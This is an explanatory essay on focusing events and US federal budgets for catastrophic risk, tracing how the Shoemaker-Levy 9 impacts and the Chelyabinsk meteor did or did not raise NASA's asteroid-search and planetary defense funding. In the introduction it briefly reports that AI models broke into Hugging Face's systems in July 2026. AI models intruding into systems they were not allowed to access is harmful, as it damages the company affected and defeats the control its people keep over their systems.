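# Focusing events and government budgets for catastrophic risk, from asteroids to AI safety

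## What is a focusing event, and how does a program get onto a government budget?

A focusing event is a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible, and that policymakers and the public learn of at the same time. Political scientists use the concept to explain why governments neglect some risks for decades and then act on them within months. Oil spills, earthquakes and terrorist attacks are the standard examples. The concept is particularly appealing for catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill people on a very large scale, because they seldom cause the steady small losses that keep legislators attentive to road safety or house fires. A shock may be needed before governments fund work to reduce catastrophic risks.

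Four events can help test whether an event that draws attention to a risk also leads governments to fund programs against it. Fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter in 1994, a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news offices and senators in 2001, and COVID-19 spread around the world in 2020. A similar question now applies to AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because AI models broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Answering it requires distinguishing how a risk gets a government's attention from how a program gets its money, which people often confuse.

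### Birkland's definition

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 and used it loosely, to mean a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. One of his symbols was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. *After Disaster* (Birkland 1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, narrowed the definition to something researchers could measure.

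A focusing event must be sudden. Because nobody can schedule it, no interest group has the advantage it would have if it were planning a protest march. Officials can also attribute a sudden disaster to chance instead of neglect. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) lists suddenness among the features that most consistently make an event influential. The event must also be relatively rare, since people get used to what happens often. Finally, it must cause harm or show that harm could follow, so near misses qualify, as does a comet striking another planet.

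The harm must also fall, or threaten to fall, on a definable area or a "community of interest", a group with a shared stake such as airline passengers. An air crash meets this condition, but the same number of deaths scattered over a country's roads does not, even though driving is more dangerous than flying. Finally, policymakers and the public must learn of the event at virtually the same time, so officials have no head start in deciding what it means.

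Birkland calls an event that meets this definition a *potential* focusing event, because it may or may not focus attention. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) describes the theory as "entirely retrodictive". Researchers can tell how strongly an event focused attention only by watching its effects, which Birkland looks for over the following two years. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, anger at the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 was just as sudden but had less concrete results. It did no visible damage, nuclear politics was already polarized, and the industry could present the accident as proof that its backup systems worked.

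An event can also bring money without much change of policy, as school shootings show. After the 1999 Columbine shooting, politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and much else. Congress ended up with harsher penalties and more funding for school security, which were among the few tools it could realistically use. DeLeo and colleagues point out more generally that many laws passed after disasters simply send extra funds to existing programs. A spending increase can therefore be the easy response, and it is poor evidence that a government has rethought a risk.

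Focusing events may draw less attention than they used to. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* tracked a year of Google searches for each of 18 hurricanes, six before COVID-19, six during it and six after. Search interest was significantly lower for the hurricanes during and after the pandemic. The finding is suggestive at most, because 18 storms is a small sample and web searches are only distantly related to votes on spending.

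### Three streams and a short window

Kingdon's larger theory explains why attention is not enough. It pictures policymaking as three streams that run more or less independently:

- **Problems** are the conditions that compete for officials' attention. They come to notice through worsening statistics, through reports that an existing program is failing, or through focusing events.
- **Proposals** are the solutions that experts, officials and advocates work on, often for years, whether or not anyone in power is asking.
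- **Politics** covers elections, pressure from interest groups, and the national mood as politicians perceive it.

A policy window is the short period when a problem has attention, a workable proposal is ready, and politicians have a motive to adopt it, all at the same time. Someone still has to connect these three things. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the "policy entrepreneurs" who do this as people who put considerable time, energy and resources into showing that their preferred solution addresses the current problem.

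A proposal usually has to exist before the focusing event. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can consider the options from scratch, and that most windows of opportunity close before anyone uses them. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and many of its provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years. Opponents of change can wait for the alarm to fade and the costs of acting to become clear, a sequence that the economist Anthony Downs named the issue-attention cycle in 1972.

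A proposal can reach the agenda and still fail to be adopted. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later work that divides Kingdon's window in two. An "agenda window" produces a proposal or a commitment to act, which must then get past vetoes and win enough votes from the parties during a "decision window".

It is therefore hard to show that a disaster caused a policy. If the winning proposal existed before the disaster, it might have passed later anyway. Birkland thinks focusing events can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but do not create new policies by themselves.

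### Why budgets jump

Punctuated equilibrium theory, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones introduced in 1993, describes the same stop-and-start pattern in policy as a whole. It assumes that officials can attend to only a few matters at once, so they under-respond to most problems while warnings pile up, and over-respond when one finally gets their attention. Budget figures fit this account. When the yearly percentage changes of many budget lines are pooled, there are far more tiny changes than a bell curve would produce, fewer moderate ones, and more very large ones. Segal and Baumgartner (2024), in *How budgets change*, followed 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2014 and found that the pattern also holds when each line is traced through time. Almost 65% of the 3,699 yearly changes belonged to runs of four years or more in one direction, so big jumps are often part of longer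 climbs.

### Crises that arrive slowly

Pandemics fit Birkland's definition badly. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, compared COVID-19 with each part of it. The pandemic was rare and harmful, but it took weeks to reach the United States, its harm was global, and health officials knew of it at least a week before the general public. It still took over the agenda of Congress and the press as a sudden disaster would. The researchers propose no longer treating sudden events and worsening statistics as separate categories, because people come to see cases as one event when they mount quickly enough. DeLeo and colleagues instead classify crises by how fast the signs of harm accumulate and how long the crisis lasts.

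| | Short crisis (weeks to a couple of months) | Long crisis (several months to years) |
|---|---|---|
| **Signs of harm build gradually** | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s: little attention from US policymakers | Avian influenza: time to prepare before a larger outbreak |
| **Signs of harm build rapidly** | SARS in 2003, most natural disasters and terrorist attacks: a burst of attention that soon fades | COVID-19: several policy windows, which legislators fill mostly with relief |

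A long emergency gives advocates more than one chance, but it also takes up effort that might have gone into preventing the next emergency. DeLeo and colleagues, writing in the middle of the pandemic, thought Congress would probably reform public health once the disease receded.

### From request to money

The yearly US federal budget process begins with the president's budget request, which proposes funding for each agency and is due on the first Monday in February, according to *The Congressional Appropriations Process* (Tollestrup, 2014). Congress can depart from the request. It sets overall totals in a budget resolution, and the House and Senate Appropriations Committees divide the money among subcommittees, each of which writes the spending bill for its own group of agencies.

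An authorization is a law that creates a program or sets its goals, and it often names a sum. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process*, that sum is only guidance on the appropriate amount. The agency cannot spend it without an appropriation, a separate law that provides "budget authority", the legal power to commit money from the Treasury. Entitlement programs such as Medicare are an exception because their money comes directly from authorizing laws. *Authorizations and Appropriations*, a government explainer, puts spending of this kind at well over half of the federal total. Asteroid searches, vaccine stockpiles and AI testing mostly depend on appropriations.

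In principle, Congress authorizes a program before funding it. This requirement comes from House and Senate rules, however, and Saturno (2020) notes in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* that Congress may still appropriate money without an authorization. The Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress, says such an appropriation "carries its own authorization". According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process*, some Treasury Department programs receive money despite never having had an explicit authorization of appropriations. A program can therefore be funded without an authorization, and having one does not guarantee funding.

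The subcommittees work from the administration's request and the previous year's spending bills, according to *The Appropriations Process*, a guide for House members. A program's base budget is the amount it receives in the regular yearly budget, and the next year's negotiation starts there. This favors existing programs, which already have a base to defend, over new ones, which have to take money from another program's base.

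Crisis money often comes through supplemental appropriations. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* distinguishes these from regular appropriations: they add funds during the fiscal year when the regular amount falls short or does not cover a need. An emergency supplemental can be large and quick, but it is a one-off and normally leaves a program's base budget unchanged.

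The regular budget process is slow. The federal fiscal year begins on October 1. If a disaster happens in March 2030, the president will already have sent Congress the budget request for the year beginning that October. The next request goes out in February 2031 and covers the year beginning in October 2031, nineteen months after the disaster. Congress can act sooner by adding money to bills already before it or by passing a supplemental appropriation.

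### An invented program

Imagine a small office that tracks some hazard on $4 million a year. Its supporters persuade Congress to authorize $20 million a year, but the appropriators leave the budget at $4 million. Then a disaster happens, and Congress gives the office an extra $50 million through an emergency supplemental appropriation. The next year, the office's budget returns to $4 million and stays there.

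| Year | Authorized | Regular appropriation | Emergency supplemental | Money received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No figure | $4 million | None | $4 million |
| 2 | $20 million | $4 million | None | $4 million |
| 3 (disaster) | $20 million | $4 million | $50 million | $54 million |
| 4 to 8 (each year) | $20 million | $4 million | None | $4 million |

The office's base budget never changed, though several accurate descriptions of its history could suggest that it did. Congress authorized five times what the office was receiving. Its funding in the disaster year was more than thirteen times that of the year before, and then fell by 93%. From year 3 to year 8 it received $74 million, an average of about $12.3 million a year, or three times the old level.

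If Congress had instead raised the base by $10 million from year 3 onward, the office would have received $84 million over the same six years and would start the ninth with a base of $14 million. One-off money can pay for a telescope or a stock of vaccine, but it is much less suited to paying the people who run the telescope or replace the vaccine when it expires.

### Four checks on whether an event moved money

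A budget increase after a disaster is weak evidence that the disaster caused it. Famous disasters are also a biased sample. Birkland concedes that scholars tend to study fields prone to disaster, and so may be picking cases by their outcome. Four questions help separate the effect of a shock from everything else that changes a budget.

When a budget increase follows an event, the first question is whether spending was already rising. In Segal and Baumgartner's figures, almost two thirds of yearly changes fall inside runs of at least four years, so the increase may be a later step in a climb that began before the event. Checking this requires comparing the increase with the earlier trend, not just with a single "before" figure. Even if spending was already rising, the event could have made it rise faster, though that is a weaker claim than saying the event started the rise.

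*Who asked for the increase, and for what stated reason?* Budget requests, committee reports and speeches in Congress often include a reason. If an agency sought the same sum before the disaster, the disaster can explain the timing or success of the request, but not where the idea came from. A request that cites the disaster is better evidence of a link, but still imperfect, because advocates have an incentive to cite a recent disaster to justify a sum they already wanted.

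*Was the money part of the base budget or one-off?* Segal and Baumgartner found that many of the largest budget declines happen in a single year, often in lines such as emergency preparedness that exist to meet temporary crises. Steady growth tends to add up to more than short bursts. Spending typically rose 6.8% a year in runs of growth that lasted four years or longer and 12.1% a year in shorter runs, but the typical total gain was 112% in the longer runs and 31% in the shorter ones.

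*What was the level five years later?* Birkland's two-year window suits a study of speeches and hearings, but it covers barely one full budget cycle after a shock. Five years cover several budget requests and always include a presidential election, and by then the program has to compete for money without fresh alarm. With inflation at 3% a year, an unchanged $4 million buys after five years what about $3.5 million bought at the start. A later event may also explain why a budget is still high, so the stated reasons for each further increase need checking too.

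## Did Shoemaker-Levy 9 bring money for finding asteroids?

Fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter in July 1994, and in 1998 NASA started a dedicated program to find near-Earth objects (NEOs), the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's. The comet probably helped the program get money, but scientists had designed much of the program before anyone had seen the comet, and NASA declined to start it in 1995, a year after the impacts. The program eventually received a few million dollars a year.

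### Before the comet

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, the geologist Walter Alvarez and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid about six miles wide had wiped out the dinosaurs. A NASA workshop in 1981 considered whether impacts still threatened people. NASA never released the workshop's findings, mainly because the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, was too busy to finish the report, according to Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*. Clark Chapman, a planetary scientist, was an insider who attended the workshop and later pressed Congress to fund asteroid searches.

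Congress became involved after a minor scare. In 1989 astronomers discovered that an asteroid, later named Asclepius, had just passed Earth. A NASA press release suggested that the asteroid would have hit Earth if it had arrived six hours earlier, although its orbit does not quite cross Earth's. According to NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), the close pass prompted the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society of aerospace engineers, to recommend more work on finding and deflecting asteroids. The society took its recommendations to the House science committee, which in September 1990 told NASA to conduct two studies, one on finding asteroids much faster and one on deflecting or destroying them.

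*The Spaceguard Survey*, chaired by the astronomer David Morrison, was the first of these studies. It concentrated on objects more than 1 km across, which could damage the global environment enough to cause mass deaths. It estimated that about two thousand such asteroids crossed Earth's orbit, and that astronomers knew of fewer than 10% of them. Six new telescopes could find about 90% in 25 years. The network would cost about $50 million to build and $10–15 million a year to run, with several countries sharing the cost. The report suggested that NASA's new spending should start at $3 million in 1993 and reach $8 million in 1997.

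NASA did not build the network. Wesley Huntress, who ran its solar system research, thought the work competed with basic science. The second study further hurt the network's chances. Its participants met privately at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1992, and the physicist Edward Teller proposed practicing with a bomb on a real asteroid. Journalists suspected that weapons scientists were looking for a new enemy now that the Cold War was over. NASA had reportedly set aside $1.5 million for better searches that year, but the awards it made in 1993 totaled less than $500,000.

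Few people outside the field took the hazard seriously. Chapman cites a poll, reported in early 1993, in which only 25% of the public had heard of it. At the start of a hearing that March, George Brown, the Democrat who chaired the House committee, conceded that members new to the subject would tend to be skeptical. He said that none of their constituents had ever died in an asteroid impact. Morrison (1999) reprinted his remarks in *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown*.

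### The impacts on Jupiter

Carolyn and Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy discovered the comet in the same month as Brown's hearing. Jupiter's gravity had already broken it up, and astronomers calculated that the pieces would hit the planet in July 1994. Twenty-one fragments hit between July 16 and 22, leaving dark marks in Jupiter's atmosphere, some as large as Earth.

The impacts gave scientists little reason to revise the odds of a collision with Earth. Jupiter is hit at least a thousand times more often than Earth, according to Chapman, and astronomers already had a good estimate of how many large objects crossed Earth's orbit. But until then the evidence of the danger had consisted of old craters, a thin layer of rock and statistics, and the people presenting it often wanted money for telescopes or weapons. In 1994 anyone with a small telescope could see the damage to Jupiter. The Hubble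 Space Telescope's pictures spread over the new World Wide Web, and the Hubble team held daily press conferences.

The impact surprised even some specialists. Heidi Hammel, who led Hubble's visible-light observations of the comet, had doubted that the telescope would see anything. In NASA's *How Historic Jupiter Comet Impact Led to Planetary Defense*, written 25 years later, she calls the event "a sort of punch in the gut". Most of the evidence that the comet changed minds consists of similar recollections by scientists who had worked on the comet or on the impact hazard.

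The comet's collision is an odd focusing event by Birkland's definition. It was rare and showed that great harm was possible, but it was hardly sudden. Astronomers predicted it a year in advance, which gave people who wanted asteroid searches time to prepare. One was Lindley Johnson, who led an Air Force team trying to persuade its superiors to track NEOs. After the prediction, the team's work became a major part of an Air Force study of future space capabilities.

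### A request, a plan and a refusal

While fragments of Shoemaker-Levy 9 were still hitting Jupiter, the House science committee amended NASA's authorization bill to require the agency to catalog, within ten years and as far as practicable, every comet and asteroid larger than 1 km whose orbit crosses Earth's. *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report* (Shoemaker, Boyarchuk and colleagues) links this request directly to public interest in the comet. The amendment passed in the House version of the bill, but because it was an authorization, it provided no money.

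In August 1994 NASA announced a committee, chaired by Eugene Shoemaker, to write the plan the House wanted. The plan was due in February 1995 and appeared in June. Chapman attributes much of the delay to Shoemaker's many commitments in the months after the impacts.

The new plan was much cheaper than the 1992 one. Electronic detectors had improved, largely through research that the Air Force sponsored, so the survey needed fewer and smaller telescopes. Shoemaker and colleagues asked for $24 million over five years and about $3.5 million a year after that. NASA was then spending about $1 million a year on searches, which Shoemaker's group expected to find only a quarter of the large objects in a decade. They expected their own plan to find 60–70% in the same time and 90% five years later, or sooner with help from the Air Force and other countries.

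NASA sent the plan to Congress in August 1995 but recommended against carrying it out, because its budget was under pressure. By then the public had lost interest in the comet, and Republicans had taken control of Congress. The parties did not disagree about asteroids, but Brown had lost the committee chair, and Terry Dawson, the aide who had kept the committee's attention on the subject, was gone. Congress held no hearing on the plan. Within Birkland's two-year window, the comet had led to a request, a committee and a plan, but NASA had not funded the survey.

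### Why the program began in 1998

In 1997, NASA adopted the survey goal of finding 90% of the potentially hazardous asteroids larger than 1 km within ten years, and included it in its strategic plan for space science. NASA's managers were rethinking the agency's purpose at the time, and two bright comets, Hyakutake in 1996 and Hale-Bopp in 1997, had revived their interest in objects that come near Earth. Little money followed at first. Chapman puts spending at $1.4–1.8 million a year and reports that some officials wrongly believed the existing searches would be enough.

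Early in 1998 Carl Pilcher, the acting head of NASA's solar system program, decided to do more and arranged for a panel to meet on March 17. On March 11 an astronomer announced that an asteroid about a mile wide, 1997 XF11, might hit Earth in 2028. The next day colleagues showed that it would not, but the story had already made headlines around the world. House staff hurriedly organized a hearing for May 21. By then the comet film *Deep Impact* was in cinemas, and the asteroid film *Armageddon* followed in July.

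*Asteroids* (1998), a NASA memo on the hearing, records that Pilcher told the subcommittee NASA had doubled the search budget to $3 million and would spend at least that much in future. The Republican chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, complained that this was still less than Shoemaker's committee had recommended. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos testified that funding was a third to a half too low. Ralph Hall, a Democrat, asked whether a calamity had to happen before anyone took the problem seriously.

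Later accounts disagree about who set the 90% goal. According to NASA's retrospective, Congress directed the agency to pursue it in 1998, and *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* (Landis, Johnson and Fast) gives the same date. *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (Morrison, 2002) credits the House committee with a mandate in 1995. The testimony from May 1998 is probably more reliable. Pilcher cited NASA's own strategic plan, and Chapman's statement to the hearing, *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids* (1998), describes the goal as one NASA had recently adopted and not yet funded. NASA seems to have set the goal itself, after about seven years of pressure from the House.

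The films could hardly have inspired that goal, which NASA had adopted the year before they came out. They probably didn't cause the budget to double either, since Pilcher had begun looking for ways to expand the searches months before either film opened, and before the XF11 scare. Advance publicity may have made the decision easier. The scare and the films do help explain why the House held its first hearing on the subject since the 1995 plan, and they gave advocates something to cite. Chapman told the subcommittee that *Deep Impact* had probably already earned more than the whole survey would cost.

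The scientists' lobbying had more to do with the funding than the comet did. Morrison, Chapman, Shoemaker and Brown made the case both before and after the comet, and the 1992 report already included the target of finding 90% of objects over 1 km. But lobbying had not been enough by itself. Between 1990 and 1993, it produced two studies and less than $500,000.

The comet led to a ten-year deadline and a second committee, whose cheaper plan became the standard against which Congress judged NASA's spending. Landis and colleagues, who all work for NASA, say the comet gave the program "significant impetus". Chapman thinks the subject might have languished without it. Both views are plausible, and the comet may well have brought the program forward by some years. But it is hard to credit the comet directly with the money. Search spending was already rising slowly, from about $1 million in 1995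 to perhaps $1.5 million before the doubling, and NASA had turned down the larger sum when memories of the comet were much fresher.

### What a few million dollars a year achieved

The 1998 increase went into NASA's regular budget and lasted, but funding grew little after that. NASA spent roughly $3–5 million a year on NEO searches for about twelve years, while Congress and NASA kept setting more ambitious goals.

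| Year | Policy | NASA's spending on searches |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Shoemaker's committee proposes $4.3 million for the first year | About $1 million |
| 1997 | NASA adopts the goal of finding 90% of objects over 1 km | $1.4–1.8 million |
| 1998 | NASA starts a dedicated program | $3 million |
| 2005 | Congress requires NASA to find 90% of objects of 140 m and larger | Less than $4 million |
| 2009 | The 2005 requirement is still in force | $3.7 million |

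US consumer prices rose by about 30% between 1998 and 2009, so the $3.7 million in 2009 was worth slightly less than the original $3 million.

Experts doubted that this would be enough. Participants at the March 1998 meeting estimated that about $4 million a year might meet the goal in 20 years, twice as long as NASA had allowed. In *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan* (1998), Chapman warned that NASA was paying to upgrade four existing search sites but had ruled out building new telescopes. Pilcher had told the House that upgrades would suffice.

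Pilcher was nearly right. By 2002 the six NASA-funded search groups had found more than 600 of the large asteroids and were ahead of schedule, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 109-158*. Morrison calculated that these discoveries had already cut the risk of an unforeseen catastrophic impact by more than half. NASA reached its 90% goal at the end of 2010, two years late, mostly with refitted old telescopes. At $3–5 million a year, the program had cost about $36–60 million over twelve years.

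That was a remarkable bargain, but two things make it look better than it was. First, astronomers had overestimated how many asteroids there were to find. In 1998 they thought there were about 2,000 larger than 1 km and knew of 245, or 12%. By 2002 the estimate had fallen to between 900 and 1,300, so those 245 were already about a fifth to a quarter of the total. Second, the Air Force paid for some of the work. It had sponsored the detectors, and Chapman credits LINEAR, a search in New Mexico that relied on military support, with more than half of the world's NEO discoveries in mid-1998.

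### The 2005 mandate

Once the survey was going well, scientists and legislators turned to smaller asteroids, which could destroy a city or a region. But Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, told the House that it was too early to extend the survey and that NASA should leave any larger search from the ground to others. Supporters kept pressing, and *An Open Letter to Congress on Near Earth Objects* (2003) still used Shoemaker-Levy 9 as an example nine years after the impacts. In December 2004, astronomers briefly thought that the newly discovered asteroid Apophis might hit Earth in 2029.

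In 2005, Congress passed the George E. Brown Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act as part of a NASA authorization law. It required NASA to find 90% of NEOs of 140 m and larger by 2020. The smaller of these objects are far more numerous and much fainter than the large ones, so finding them required better telescopes, but the Act provided no money. For the next five years, NASA's annual search budget stayed below $4 million, about 0.02% of the agency's spending and less than its headquarters staff spent on travel, as Dreier (2019) notes in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*.

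In 2009 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that NASA could not meet the 2020 deadline. SpaceNews reported that the committee blamed this partly on Congress, which had appropriated no new funds for the survey. The administration had not asked for new funds either. According to Dreier's figures, it requested $4.1 million for 2008, $3.7 million for 2009 and $3.8 million for 2010.

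## Did the Chelyabinsk meteor raise planetary defense spending?

The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk in 2013 probably did little to raise NASA's spending on planetary defense, the work of finding asteroids and comets that could hit Earth and preparing to deflect them or limit the damage. Spending grew from $3.3 million in 2008 to $137.8 million in 2023, but NASA asked for the first large increase three years before the meteor, as part of a plan to send astronauts to an asteroid, and most of the later growth paid for two spacecraft. The meteor had a clearer effect on policy, and it may also have helped NASA keep money it was already seeking.

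### The explosion and the response

On the morning of February 15, 2013, an asteroid about 18 meters across entered the atmosphere at more than eleven miles per second and blew apart 14 miles above the ground. According to NASA's *Five Years after the Chelyabinsk Meteor* (2018), the explosion released as much energy as 440,000 tons of TNT and blew out windows over 200 square miles. It injured more than 1,600 people, mostly through broken glass. Nobody had seen the asteroid coming, because it was far smaller than the objects NASA was trying to catalog and came from the direction of the Sun, where telescopes on the ground cannot look.

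The meteor fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event much better than the Jupiter comet does. It was sudden, rare and harmful, it struck a definable area, and officials learned of it from the same dashboard-camera videos as everyone else. But the people it hurt were Russian, which counted against it because the budget that mattered most was American.

Witnesses made a large difference to how much attention Chelyabinsk received. In December 2018 another asteroid exploded over the Bering Sea with about 40% of Chelyabinsk's energy. Jeff Foust reported in SpaceNews (2019) that the event came to light only months later, when it appeared on a list of fireballs that US military satellites had detected.

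Congress reacted to Chelyabinsk within weeks. The House science committee held hearings on March 19 and April 10, 2013, and a Senate subcommittee held one on March 20. At the first hearing, a member asked NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, what the country could do if an asteroid were due to hit in three weeks, and Bolden said to pray.

The United Nations also acted, on a plan drafted before the meteor. On the day of the explosion, a UN working group was meeting in Vienna to finish its recommendations on asteroid impacts. The General Assembly then endorsed two new bodies, a network of observatories to share warnings and a group of space agencies to plan deflection missions. Both first met in 2014. The meteor surely drew attention to the recommendations.

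American policy moved more slowly. In 2014 the House passed a NASA authorization bill that repeated the 2005 survey mandate and called for a budget that would let NASA meet the 2020 deadline, but the bill never became law. In January 2016 NASA created the Planetary Defense Coordination Office, which oversees the searches, issues warnings and leads the government's planning for an impact. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2025) traces the office to the Inspector General's September 2014 audit. The auditors found a single official running a loose collection of research projects and recommended a formal program, and NASA officials used that recommendation to justify the new office. The meteor may have made the audit more likely, but the office opened almost three years after the explosion.

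### Dreier's comparison of events and budgets

In 2023, Casey Dreier, the head of space policy at the Planetary Society, a nonprofit that campaigns for space exploration, tried to explain why NASA was spending 42 times as much on planetary defense as in 2008, or about 30 times as much after inflation. The arguments for planetary defense had hardly changed, since scientists had understood for decades that a large impact would be terrible.

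Dreier listed the best-known events beside the policies and funding requests of the time:

| Year | Event | Policy | NASA's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Asteroid Asclepius passes close to Earth | None | None listed |
| 1990 | Scientists identify the Chicxulub crater, left by the dinosaur-killing asteroid | Congress orders a study of asteroid searches | None listed |
| 1992 | Astronomers rediscover the comet Swift-Tuttle | None | None listed |
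| 1994 | Shoemaker-Levy 9 hits Jupiter | House asks for a survey of objects over 1 km | None listed |
| 1998 | *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* open | NASA begins the survey | About $4 million a year |
| 2004 | Close approach of Apophis | None | About $4 million |
| 2005 | None | Congress orders a survey down to 140 m | About $4 million |
| 2013 | Chelyabinsk | None | $20 million |
| 2014 | None | House bill repeats the 140 m order | $40 million |

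Dreier concluded that events like these had driven policy but not budgets. New directives from Congress didn't come with money. Budgets grew mainly because NASA asked for more, which it did when planetary defense was useful to a larger part of the agency, such as human spaceflight. Dreier also credited individual champions inside NASA and in Congress, particularly in the early years.

The table alone is weak evidence for this. Dreier chose its nine rows by hand, and the study has no statistical test. A reader who saw only the last two rows might well conclude that Chelyabinsk had doubled the budget. Dreier's case depends instead on the reasons NASA gave for each increase.

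### Searching for somewhere to send astronauts

The first jump came in the request for fiscal 2011, which the White House sent to Congress in February 2010. NASA wanted $20.4 million for asteroid searches, more than five times the $3.8 million it had requested for 2010. The increase was mainly meant to support human spaceflight and had little to do with impacts. NASA had been working on Constellation, a program to return astronauts to the Moon by 2020, until a review committee declared it unsustainable in 2009 and suggested other destinations, including a near-Earth asteroid. The administration canceled Constellation in the 2011 request, where NASA explained that more searching would find asteroids that astronauts could visit or use as a source of materials. In June 2010 the administration directed NASA, in its national space policy, to send people to an asteroid by 2025.

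For fiscal 2014 NASA asked for $40 million. By then it was planning the Asteroid Redirect Mission, in which a robotic spacecraft would move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to explore. NASA had not yet found a suitable asteroid, and it wrote in the request that the wider search would support the mission.

NASA had probably settled most of this second increase before the meteor. Agencies send their proposals to the White House the autumn before a request is published, and the asteroid mission was not a reaction to Chelyabinsk. The Keck Institute for Space Studies, a research center at the California Institute of Technology, had published a design for such a mission in April 2012, and journalists reported in January 2013 that the White House was considering it. But the 2014 request was late, and the White House published it on April 10, 2013, eight weeks after the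 explosion. Someone could still have raised the figure in the final weeks, or decided against cutting it.

NASA's page *Five Years after the Chelyabinsk Meteor* gives the meteor more credit. NASA describes its search program as growing "in response to increased awareness of asteroid impact risks", and Lindley Johnson, by then its planetary defense officer, who had worked on the problem since the 1990s, calls the explosion "a cosmic wake-up call". But the page has no budget figures and doesn't identify any budget request that changed because of the meteor. In SpaceNews, Foust, like Dreier, attributes the early increase to the planned astronaut mission.

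Dreier's evidence also has a weakness, because NASA officials who cared mostly about impacts had good reason to present the searches as help for the president's asteroid mission, which was getting the funding. Their stated reasons show which argument they expected to work inside the administration, but the danger of an impact may still have played a part in the decision.

The meteor is more likely to have mattered once the request reached Congress. Many Republicans disliked the Asteroid Redirect Mission, and in July 2013 the House science committee approved a bill that would have forbidden it. Congress nevertheless funded the asteroid searches, at about $40 million for 2014, and continued to do so after the mission was abandoned. Legislators would have had little reason to keep funding the searches if they had seen them only as a way to find a destination for astronauts, but shortly before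 approving the 2014 money they had held three hearings on the danger of asteroid impacts. The funding also had support apart from Chelyabinsk, since NASA could cite the 2005 mandate, and $40 million was only about 0.2% of the agency's budget, too little to attract much opposition.

### A test mission and a laboratory in Maryland

The next big increase had even less to do with the meteor. Congress gave planetary defense $150 million for fiscal 2019, about three times the earlier level by Dreier's account. Much of it was for the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a spacecraft that NASA would crash into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 meters wide, to change its path. Dimorphos circles a larger asteroid, Didymos, so astronomers could measure the effect by timing its orbit. DART launched in November 2021 and hit Dimorphos in September 2022, shortening the orbit by about half an hour, the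 first time anyone had deliberately changed an asteroid's path.

In January 2013, a month before the Chelyabinsk explosion, the European Space Agency was already inviting scientists to suggest experiments for a joint version of the DART mission. Dreier attributes DART's funding mostly to the needs of the Applied Physics Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins University center in Maryland that built the spacecraft. The laboratory was finishing several other missions and had no planetary mission to follow them, so it lobbied NASA and Congress for DART, which would keep its engineers employed. From 2017, Congress gave DART money that NASA had not requested, and Dreier thinks Maryland's members were the likely reason.

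NASA had its own reasons to like DART. The mission was cheap and quick for a space mission, and it suited a new head of science who thought NASA should do work of direct use to the public. Several NASA centers also got to test new technology on the spacecraft, which gave them a reason to want the project to continue.

This history supports Dreier's claim that planetary defense grew when it solved somebody else's problem. It fits less well with Dreier's description of Congress as unwilling or unable to increase funding by itself, because Congress acted first on DART. Its members seem to have been willing to approve more money than requested when the project meant work for their own state.

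Dreier's study dates both the Planetary Defense Coordination Office and its separate budget line to 2019, but NASA and its inspector general date the office's creation to January 2016. The office, one of the clearest policy changes after Chelyabinsk, therefore existed for about three years before planetary defense had its own budget line.

### Why the telescope had to wait

The budget line made the most difference to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that NASA is building to find most of the remaining asteroids of 140 m and larger. It will detect the infrared light that asteroids give off when warmed by the Sun, which makes dark asteroids easier to see and lets astronomers estimate their size more accurately. From space it can also look closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground can. NASA requires it to find two thirds of the potentially hazardous objects in that size range within five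 years, and hopes for 90% in twelve.

Scientists had been proposing the telescope for years under the name NEOCam. They entered it in NASA's Discovery program, a competition for planetary science missions that cost between about $500 million and $1 billion. It reached the final round, and NASA paid for further study, but it never won. NASA chooses Discovery missions for what they could teach scientists about the solar system. NEOCam would have done some of that, but its main purpose was to catalog dangerous objects.

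According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, planetary defense has long been at a disadvantage because NASA's science directorate exists mainly to explore, and many researchers thought scarce money should go to discovery before practical uses. An internal NASA study in 2023 found that planetary defense had lost out to expensive Mars projects, among other things. NASA never released the study, because its writers expected the agency's leaders to object.

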